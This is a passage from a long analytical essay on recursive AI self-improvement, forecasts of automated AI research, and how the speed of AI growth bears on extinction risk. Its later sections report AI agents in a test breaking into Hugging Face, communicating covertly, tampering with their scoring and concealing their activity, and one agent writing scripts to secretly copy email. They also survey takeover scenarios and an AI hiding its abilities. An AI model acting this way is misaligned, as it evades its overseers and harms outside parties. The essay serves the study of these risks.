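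Li and colleagues calculated what that interval would imply if taken at face value. They assumed r followed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. In the cases where r is above 1, the median time from full automation to the blow-up was 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r just above 1, where growth accelerates very gradually. Li and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration and don't claim that the interval is right.

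### Limits on the loop

The equation assumes that research increases in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and a fast loop would leave little time to build more. Suppose research effort depends on AI labour to the power a and on experimental computing power to the power 1 − a. If computing power is fixed, m becomes a × λ − β. With the Cambridge values, m is positive only if labour's share a exceeds 0.72. At a = 0.6, m is −0.17. This calculation may underestimate m, because better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

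Experiments also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. Ord's paper focuses on the *generation time*, his term for how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they cover so little of what makes AI good at research.

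He proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero, and falls fast enough. If the loop always takes at least one month, a year contains at most twelve rounds, each adding a finite amount, so the total stays finite. The size of each improvement makes little difference to this result. If the nth round takes 1/n of a month, the curve never reaches infinity, even with huge gains in every round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, it does reach infinity, even when the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

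Such a limit might do little to keep people safe, since growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. Li and colleagues show this with a version of the feedback equation in which improvements take a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. Any delay prevents growth from reaching infinity, but with a three-month delay and the Cambridge values, the *number of doublings* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had doubled ten times by some date, it would have doubled about twenty times half a year later. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then to become exponential at a faster rate once the time can't shrink further, and finally to plateau. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would fit ten years of progress into each year.

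The third limit is work that AI can't yet do. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous and people still did the other 10% at their old pace, the project would go only ten times as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, after several researchers remarked that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. By this analogy, an agent's early results can overstate how useful it will remain, because a robot with a short reach quickly strips the lower branches and then has little left to do. Early results can also understate what a slightly better agent could do, because a slightly longer arm would bring a whole new layer of the tree within reach.

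### How late an explosion could be recognised

Li and colleagues tested whether a government could wait until the data show an explosion and then act. In their model, progress comes as separate improvements that arrive at random, and they ask how many an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% error rate. The setting strongly favours the observer, who sees every improvement the moment it happens and knows when the process began, how fast it was then, and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. The table uses the Cambridge values and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months.

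| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until detection | Months left before the blow-up (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4–6.9 |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.1–0.6 |

The warning comes early if progress consists of many small steps, but only days or weeks ahead if it consists of a few leaps. Li and colleagues say the step size has no direct counterpart in real data, but one public project offers a rough comparison. According to The Decoder, 82 steps produced a 33-fold speed-up in the contest to train a small language model quickly that METR used for its cost comparison. That averages about 4.4% per step, which falls between the first two rows. But this is only one narrow task, and a leap such as a new training method might look nothing like it.

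Real observers would do worse than the table shows, because they see model releases and company reports months after the fact and don't know how strong the acceleration would be. Ord also shows that, without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out, because later growth could always reverse the conclusion. He gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Someone who knew only the feedback equation above would think an explosion was starting, but if the pattern continued, the curve would never become infinite. Ord still counts increasing returns as some evidence of an explosion, and he suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times.

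Li and colleagues also calculate that if improvements come as doublings and a response takes twelve months to prepare, preparation has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready. In their illustration, the doubling time is already 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, so a response started that day would have less than a 95% chance of being ready.

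### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI has long helped to build AI, so examples of it doing so can't show that m is above zero. The best evidence on the size of the effect is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project infers that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

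The feedback equation gives a rough idea of how far that is from a self-sustaining loop. To progress at 1.7 times the old rate, a company would need 70% more research effort if λ is 1, but only 46% more if λ is 1.40. In these cases, AI would be supplying between a third and two fifths of the total effort. If a fixed number of humans supplies the rest, the effective value of m is AI's share × λ − β. With the Cambridge values this is about −0.6, so today's loop would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. It would become positive once AI's share passed 72%. If AI labour could replace human labour one for one, reaching that share would take only about two and a half more doublings of the software level. If AI remains unable to do some research tasks, it could take far longer.

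The AI companies' own measures mostly count activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing code by hand to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write whole files. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that share is a weak measure of research speed because code differs greatly in value and choosing what to build is a separate job. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day, though an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's report warned that extra computing power makes the effect harder to interpret and that people still do important steering.

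OpenAI's figures for spending on agents per researcher have the same weakness. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a chart on which median daily spending rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August, before reaching the $2,400 that OpenAI reported for October. He guesses that the steep rise began in late July because staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a new model led OpenAI's staff to hand more research to agents, which is the first half of the loop. The chart doesn't show whether the extra agent work made the next model arrive sooner, which is the second half.

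Google's leaders have made similar claims with fewer numbers. The personal blog post *2027*, a weak source, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that in November OpenAI rated its latest model "High" for AI self-improvement.

Naam concludes that forecasters have badly overestimated how much research AI can take over, because the tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google are short. He blames benchmarks, which test clear-cut tasks more than the messy ones that fill a researcher's day. If he is right, the assumption that AI supplies all the research effort will take much longer to come true than benchmark trends imply, and the messy work would hold back the rest. But his argument uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because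 the company has not published comparable figures. The two findings are also compatible, since agents that fail at most long tasks could still make researchers 1.7 times as productive by doing thousands of short ones.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters have since revised their dates several times, using two milestones. At the "automated coder" milestone, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the later "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

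*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement establishes the right threshold, so these dates depend a good deal on judgment. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate.

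In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and to extrapolate until the speed-up matches what an automated coder would provide. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, at the time gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

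METR's report from Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds in November. A 1.7-times speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and they all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the conclusion.

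Their record so far suggests the original scenario was too fast, but by less than sceptics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July put it at about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The November forecast therefore depends on progress speeding up from the pace they had measured by July. Most of the new evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's investigation at a single company.

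Zvi Mowshowitz, whose probability for 2027 is a little lower, thinks some forecasters treat a real possibility as the baseline. Unless there is a slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also criticizes people for needing METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

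All these dates are for when AI takes over research. In the feedback equation, that determines only where the effort comes from, not whether m is above zero. Two people could both expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but disagree completely about what happens in 2028, because one thinks good ideas will keep coming and the other expects them to run out or be delayed by a lack of chips.

### What AI researchers think

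For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

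Most interviewees expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

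The interviewees explained the split in different ways. People at the companies said they had seen colleagues' arguments that progress would stall proved wrong year after year. Academics said their peers remember decades of broken promises about AI and work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split also arises partly because people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and because companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. None of these explanations settles who is right about the technology. Company researchers see newer systems than academics do, but the improvement of their own tools is weak evidence about whether ideas will get harder to find.

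The sample is a weak guide to the opinion of the field. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and they may care about the subject more than most. Ten came through personal connections or other interviewees' recommendations, and seven through searches for work on topics such as recursive self-improvement. The interviews are also old by the standards of this debate. One frontier researcher proposed a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and thought reaching it might take another five doublings. Todd's estimate for November 2026 already reaches 40 hours on benchmark-style tasks.

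## How the speed of growth could raise or lower extinction risk

To estimate extinction risk from a growth rate, a forecaster needs an argument about how speed affects people's chances of preventing a disaster. Fast progress could leave too little time to make AI safe, but it could also shorten a dangerous period. Other people think speed hardly matters, either because superintelligence would kill everyone at any pace of development or because AI will gain power slowly even if it improves quickly.

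### Less time to respond

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give the most direct argument that speed is dangerous. In short:

1. AI will make technology and society change very quickly.
2. People need time to make good choices, so faster change gives them less control over events.
3. Events could become so fast that human choices have almost no effect.
4. A future that people have no part in choosing will probably be bad for them.

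This argument is about losing control, and extinction would be only one possible result. Grace and Young list two objections, that AI may not bring such rapid change and that it may also speed up how people make decisions. The second is harder to answer, because the danger comes from the difference between the speed of change and the speed of decisions.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, turn that difference into a condition:

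τ_AI < τ_response

Here τ_AI is the typical time between important changes in the AI systems in use, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put adequate protection in place. When the condition holds, the next change arrives before people have finished dealing with the last one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this doesn't prove that safeguards are failing, or even that the gap between capability and control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a company can hold a model back until it is ready.

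A company might release a better model every four months and need nine months to understand each one and build safeguards for it. If it works on several models at once, its safeguards stay nine months behind, which is 2.25 doublings at a four-month doubling time. The gap stays the same in doublings unless the doubling time shrinks, but the absolute gap in whatever is doubling keeps growing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no common scale for capability and control, so the claim that one is growing faster than the other means little until someone specifies the dangerous behaviour and the safeguard. They add that a gap can be safe for a while even if it is widening, and that a constant gap can already be unsafe.

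How fast growth is still matters a great deal to anyone whose own pace is fixed. The table shows what three invented quantities (a nine-month response, a stretch of six doublings and a three-month lead) amount to at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth during a nine-month response | Time to pass through six doublings | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 48 months | 1.3 times |
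| 4 months | 4.8 times | 24 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 512 times | 6 months | 8 times |

If safeguards take about eight months to develop and AI capability doubles every eight months, the safeguards will have been built for a system about half as capable as the newest one. If capability doubles every month instead, they will have been built for a system so much weaker that the tests might be irrelevant.

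There is some evidence that people respond slowly when AI systems escape control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises the think tank ran in April and June 2025, in which an AI company had to deal quickly with a simulated loss of control. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could already do or would soon be able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

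The same case also supports the objection. Hugging Face caught the intruders largely with its own AI-based defences, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, so AI shortened the defenders' response time. AI could speed up safety research in the same way. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that making AI safe will probably depend on using each generation of models to help align the next. This works better if the generations are close together in ability, which is a reason to worry more about large jumps in ability than about a high average speed.

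But AI can't shorten every part of a response. Laws, industry standards and international agreements take months or years to negotiate, and safeguards need testing. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in text a model reads. If that is right, a safety measure caused the problem, and a more rushed developer would be less likely to catch such a mistake.

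### Warnings and races

Faster growth could also leave people too little time to act on warnings. Suppose AI becomes able to do visible damage six doublings before it becomes able to take over, and a government needs 18 months after the first serious incident to pass and enforce a law. With a four-month doubling time, the law would take effect six months before AI could take over, but with a one-month doubling time, it would take effect a year after.

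Slower growth can make warnings more useful only if AI passes through a middle stage, where it is dangerous enough to alarm people but can't yet defeat them, and only if people need more time to respond. An AI that hid its abilities until it could win would give no useful warning at any speed. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the world, and that Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown within about two months. OpenAI also warned that work could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". The warning therefore reached the right people quickly, but agreeing that progress should slow is much easier than arranging it. Slower growth would give governments and companies more time to arrange a slowdown, though they might not use it.

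The third argument is that the faster AI capability grows, the further a company falls behind its competitors when it pauses to test a model. During a three-month pause, rivals' capability grows by about 30% if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if it doubles every month. A company that believes its rivals are reckless may therefore decide that skipping the tests is the responsible choice.

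A company with a three-month lead can spend those three months on testing and finish level with its rivals, whatever the growth rate. Faster growth only increases how much of an advantage it gives up by doing so. Racing can also speed up progress, because companies that race each other spend more. If fast progress and careless testing occur together, racing may have caused both. Grace and Young object more generally that nobody knows whether AI will make the world's many competitive situations better or worse. The racing argument is most convincing where a single lead could decide the whole competition, so its strength depends partly on whether automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion.

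### When slowing down could add to the risk

People who want faster progress can argue from safety too:

1. An aligned superintelligence could remove most other threats to humanity.
2. Each year without one leaves people exposed to those threats.
3. Delay therefore adds to total risk, unless it makes the superintelligence safer by at least as much.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quantified this argument for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. Each year of delay would then lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. He compared this with the risks that accumulate each year from other dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids.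 Using Toby Ord's estimates, he put these at about 0.003 percentage points a year in total, so a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it would add from these other dangers.

From Ord's figures, McAleese calculated a risk of about 8% this century from other technologies that people have yet to develop, such as engineered diseases, compared with 10% from AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help people deal with these other risks. McAleese leaves open whether developing superintelligence faster would reduce the total risk, but says it might if the other risks are higher than AI's or rising.

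But comparing 8% with 10% overstates the case for haste, because the decision is about one more year. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the one point that a year of alignment research is assumed to gain. The result also holds under a less generous assumption about research. If each year of work removed 2% of the remaining AI risk, the yearly gain would start at one point and would not fall to 0.08 points until the risk from AI was down to 4%.

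McAleese's one point a year is the weakest number here. He assumes a constant rate because he expects more researchers and increasingly relevant systems to make up for the easy problems running out. If research today is nearly useless because the dangerous systems don't exist yet, a year of delay now gains very little. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Delaying superintelligence would then not leave people without help against engineered diseases. But this approach would need cooperation on several technologies at once, and cooperation on one is already hard.

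His calculation also leaves out AI that already exists. If current models added half a percentage point of risk each year, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, they would cancel half the gain from a year's delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists longer exposure to such risk among fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A natural reply is that governments could restrict the dangerous existing models during a pause, which is easier than restricting models nobody has built.

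### Stockpiled chips and rivals

Another item on Bostrom's list is an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips or better algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Suppose governments stop all large training runs for two years while factories keep producing chips, and the available computing power doubles every six months. When the ban ends, a developer could train with 16 times as much computing power as in the last run before the ban. McAleese worries more that cheap chips would let many more groups build superintelligence, including small ones with no safety staff.

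A pause would not make AI more capable in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, because without the pause developers would have reached the same 16-fold increase on the same date and made other advances on the way. But people would lose experience with the models in between, which would have shown them what goes wrong at each stage. A pause that also limited chip production would build up less of an overhang, although Bostrom's version of the overhang includes progress in algorithms, which is harder to stop because it needs no factory.

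Rivals are a bigger problem for a pause by one company or country. Bostrom notes that the work may move to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states", into secret projects or into the military. This matters more when growth is steep. As the table above shows, a developer that stops for a year while a rival continues falls three doublings behind if the doubling time is four months, and twelve behind if it is one month. Whether slowing down raises or lowers the risk therefore depends heavily on who else slows down.

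### Bostrom on when to wait

Bostrom's paper has a reputation as a case for speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it accelerationism and finds that position "abhorrent". But its main result concerns how long people live, and it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of extinction risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 years if superintelligence cures ageing. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, lengthens the average life if

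(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Someone could accept this entirely and still believe that launching at once makes extinction much more likely. The model simply counts a longer life for the survivors as worth the gamble.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations would want a much lower risk before going ahead. Bostrom wrote in the discussion of the paper that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he endorses overall. In a preface to the paper, he explains that he had planned to work out which timing minimises existential risk but set this aside for later.

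Bostrom expects safety research that could lower extinction risk to speed up once AGI exists. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterward, they can test AGI itself and use its abilities in their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then wait, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

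If Bostrom is right, a month of delay just after AGI is worth far more than a month of delay today. But his plan needs developers to stop when they would lose the most ground to rivals. If automated research has cut the doubling time to a month, each month of waiting gives a rival another doubling. Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over the timing, and that his models don't imply a particular policy.

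Speeding up AI progress now might make the most dangerous stretch go more slowly. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant leans mildly towards speeding up now but wants to slow the intelligence explosion. They argue that if AI can automate research sooner, the world will have fewer chips at that point, so a lack of computing power will slow the explosion. They also argue that society would recognise the danger earlier, but admit to changing sides often. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* instead expects takeoff to be slower if AGI arrives later. It agrees that a slow takeoff is safer, because institutions get more warning and can use AI labour to solve problems as they appear. Two groups that want a slow takeoff could therefore support opposite policies today, and neither has data on takeoff to settle the disagreement.

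### If alignment fails at any pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think a somewhat slower race would save anyone. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they can't choose what a system will end up wanting.
2. A superintelligence with goals of its own would take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
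3. Alignment has to work on the first AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second attempt.
4. Nobody is close to having methods that reliable.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the conclusion in its title from premises that don't include a growth rate. Building superintelligence in 2035 instead of 2028 would help only if researchers developed the missing alignment methods in those seven years, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the field needs much longer than that.

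Many of the first objections are to the second premise. Gowers used to argue that an AI could not want to kill anybody without having wants of its own, but now counts this among the objections that have standard answers. One answer is that a system can pursue a goal effectively without feeling anything. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that more resources and continued operation could help an AI achieve many different goals, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist people who try to stop it.

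The third premise matters more for the question of speed. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and fix failures while the models are still too weak to do lasting harm, and the first dangerous model will closely resemble one they have already studied. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there must still be a first system that could kill everyone, and that it differs from all earlier ones in having that ability. Both points are reasonable. The disagreement is about how much a system's behaviour changes when it becomes harder to stop, and a small increase in general ability might still make it much harder to stop.

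Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, slowing down could achieve a good deal. They want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help manage the transition. A slowdown of a year or two could give countries time to negotiate such a treaty, and a ban lasting decades could give researchers time to find ways to make superintelligence safe.

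Slower development would lower the risk of extinction over any fixed period. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that superintelligence is built by 2036, and thinks it is 99% likely to kill everyone soon afterward. Her risk of extinction by 2036 is about 79%. If a treaty cut the chance of building it by then to 20%, the risk would fall to about 20%. A forecaster's ten-year estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on the pace of development, even if she thinks pace makes no difference to what superintelligence would do.

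### If adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think speed matters little because a new AI method changes the world only after people have built useful products from it and organisations have rearranged their work around those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI will have small effects. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

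Applied to extinction, the argument is that a clever system can do only as much damage as its access allows. People and organisations grant access slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a steep rise in test scores would still leave plenty of time to find and correct problems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to react quickly to harms nobody predicted, because they distrust both prediction and attempts to prevent all harm.

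The incidents of 2026 test the claim about access. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no bank or army had adopted them. OpenAI kept them in separate closed environments and expected them to work alone. The Indian Express reports that they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them or to conceal what they were doing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions other cases, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions and agents that attacked a software repository while trying to upload malicious code.

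These cases suggest that slow adoption is not enough of a safeguard on its own. The agents reached other organisations' computers before any customer had decided to trust them, so customers' caution made no difference. A developer is always the first to use its own models, and it does so immediately. If AI companies also hand their research to agents, as the previous section described, adoption will be fastest where it does most to speed up further progress.

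The cases fit the normal-technology view better in other respects. The agents were looking for information about a test, one company's defences stopped them, and nobody has reported lasting damage on a scale that threatens a country, let alone humanity. Stricter isolation, an ordinary security measure, would have prevented much of what happened. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and note that the safety community has mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that such events "could easily occur in financial markets". That would be much worse, but agents would need to have access to those markets already or break in, and July's events show only that they can break into some systems.

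### Which routes need steep growth

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. The five resulting categories cover every case, and the paper includes a scenario for each. It doesn't sort the categories by speed, so the last column of the table is an inference from the scenarios.

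| Who intends to kill | What happens in the scenario | Does it need steep growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, and solar panels replace farmland until most people starve | No. AI has to outcompete people, but this could take decades |
| States | Drone fleets retaliate automatically under fixed rules, and border clashes grow into a world war | No. The danger comes from fast decisions, which existing AI could make |
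| Institutions | Robotics companies become self-sufficient and fight their governments, and one releases a pathogen | Partly. Fast growth lets companies gain strength before legislatures act |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses killing everyone in simulated worlds, then does it with AI's help | Partly. Fast growth gives attackers new tools before defenders are ready |
| AI itself | A social media AI obtains a more general AI, they take over the internet, and AI later uses people as raw material | Not in this scenario, but a sudden jump in ability would make it easier |

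Even the last scenario, in which the social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing the code it needs, contains no intelligence explosion. Most of the dated events in the scenarios fall between 2025 and 2030, but that is a claim about when AI reaches certain abilities. If progress were half as fast, the first two stories could unfold in almost the same way at later dates. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues that AI could pose an existential risk without being superintelligent, or even as capable as a human.

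The first route also poses a problem for the normal-technology view. Slow adoption protects people from a sudden takeover, but in this route adoption itself leads to their deaths. Each step is profitable or popular, and by the time people want to reverse it, they have lost their economic and political power. A slower process would give them more chances to notice what is happening, but they might still fail to act.

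Some scenarios would also stop short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that someone who predicts extinction must explain why nobody survives, since people live in many places and in very different conditions. Critch and Tsimerman would count a war or pathogen that killed "almost all" humans as omnicide, even though it would leave survivors. Faster AI progress makes the early steps of such a disaster harder to prevent, but it has much less effect on whether a remote community survives the last ones. That would change if an AI kept searching for survivors, so speed and extinction are most closely linked when AI itself has a reason to kill everyone.

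### Observations that would separate the views

People could test part of this disagreement within a year or two, most easily by measuring response times. AI companies could publish how long they took to notice, understand and fix each incident, alongside the release dates of new models. The argument that faster growth is riskier because it leaves less time to respond would be much weaker if AI-based monitoring cut the delay from days to minutes while models kept improving at the same rate. It would mostly still hold if detection improved but fixes and laws took as long as before.

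In another useful test, developers could take safety methods tuned on one model and apply them unchanged to several others, some slightly more capable and some much more capable. If the methods failed more often after larger jumps in capability, that would support people who want slow, continuous progress. If they failed often even after small jumps, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, since halving the speed would then do little good. If they worked well even after large jumps, speed would look less dangerous and Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth premise would look weaker.

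Bostrom's advice depends on safety improving fastest just after a new system exists. Companies could check this on ordinary models by recording how much they reduce dangerous behaviour in the months before and after a model is finished. If they reduced it no more in the later months, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI and pause there. If the argument about overhangs is right, capabilities should jump back towards the old trend line after any long pause in training, instead of resuming at the old pace from where they stopped.

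The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be agents gaining lasting control of something important that nobody had connected them to. Their view would gain support if ordinary security measures contained a run of incidents and harm rose only where organisations had given agents more access.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the hardest to test, because good behaviour by weak systems is only slight evidence against it. An AI that expected to lose a fight with humans would have a reason to behave well whatever its goals were. Researchers might get stronger evidence if they could read a system's goals directly and show that the readings stayed accurate as the system became more capable.

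## Calculating risk along a growth path

Arguing that rapid AI growth is dangerous doesn't establish how large the risk is. Forecasters can estimate the risk either by multiplying the probabilities of the events that lead to a catastrophe or by adding up the danger month by month as AI becomes more capable. Multiplying is simpler, but it tends to hide the effect of speed in probabilities that seem unrelated to it.

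### A chain of conditional probabilities

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the route to disaster into four steps. It starts with *transformative AI*, which would let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Each step has a probability:

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period T.
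- p2 is the probability that AI then takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
- p3 is the probability that an AI that has taken over has goals that conflict with long-run human flourishing.
- p4 is the probability that an AI that took over with good goals is not *corrigible*, meaning that it won't correct those goals if they turn out to be mistaken or stop fitting the circumstances.

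The total is

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The first term covers an AI whose goals are bad from the start, and the second covers one that starts well and goes wrong later. For example, an AI-run economy might emit a pollutant that proves deadly only after decades, while the AI resists any attempt to change course. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, so the result is a probability of existential catastrophe.

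They also fill in the formula for several outlooks, matched to the published p(doom) figures of well-known people. They warn that the values of p1 to p4 are their own illustrations, not those people's views, and they know of no survey asking experts for the four numbers. The last column below divides p(doom) by p1 to give the risk once transformative AI has arrived.

| Growiec and Prettner's label | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | Risk after arrival |
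|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 100% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 2% |

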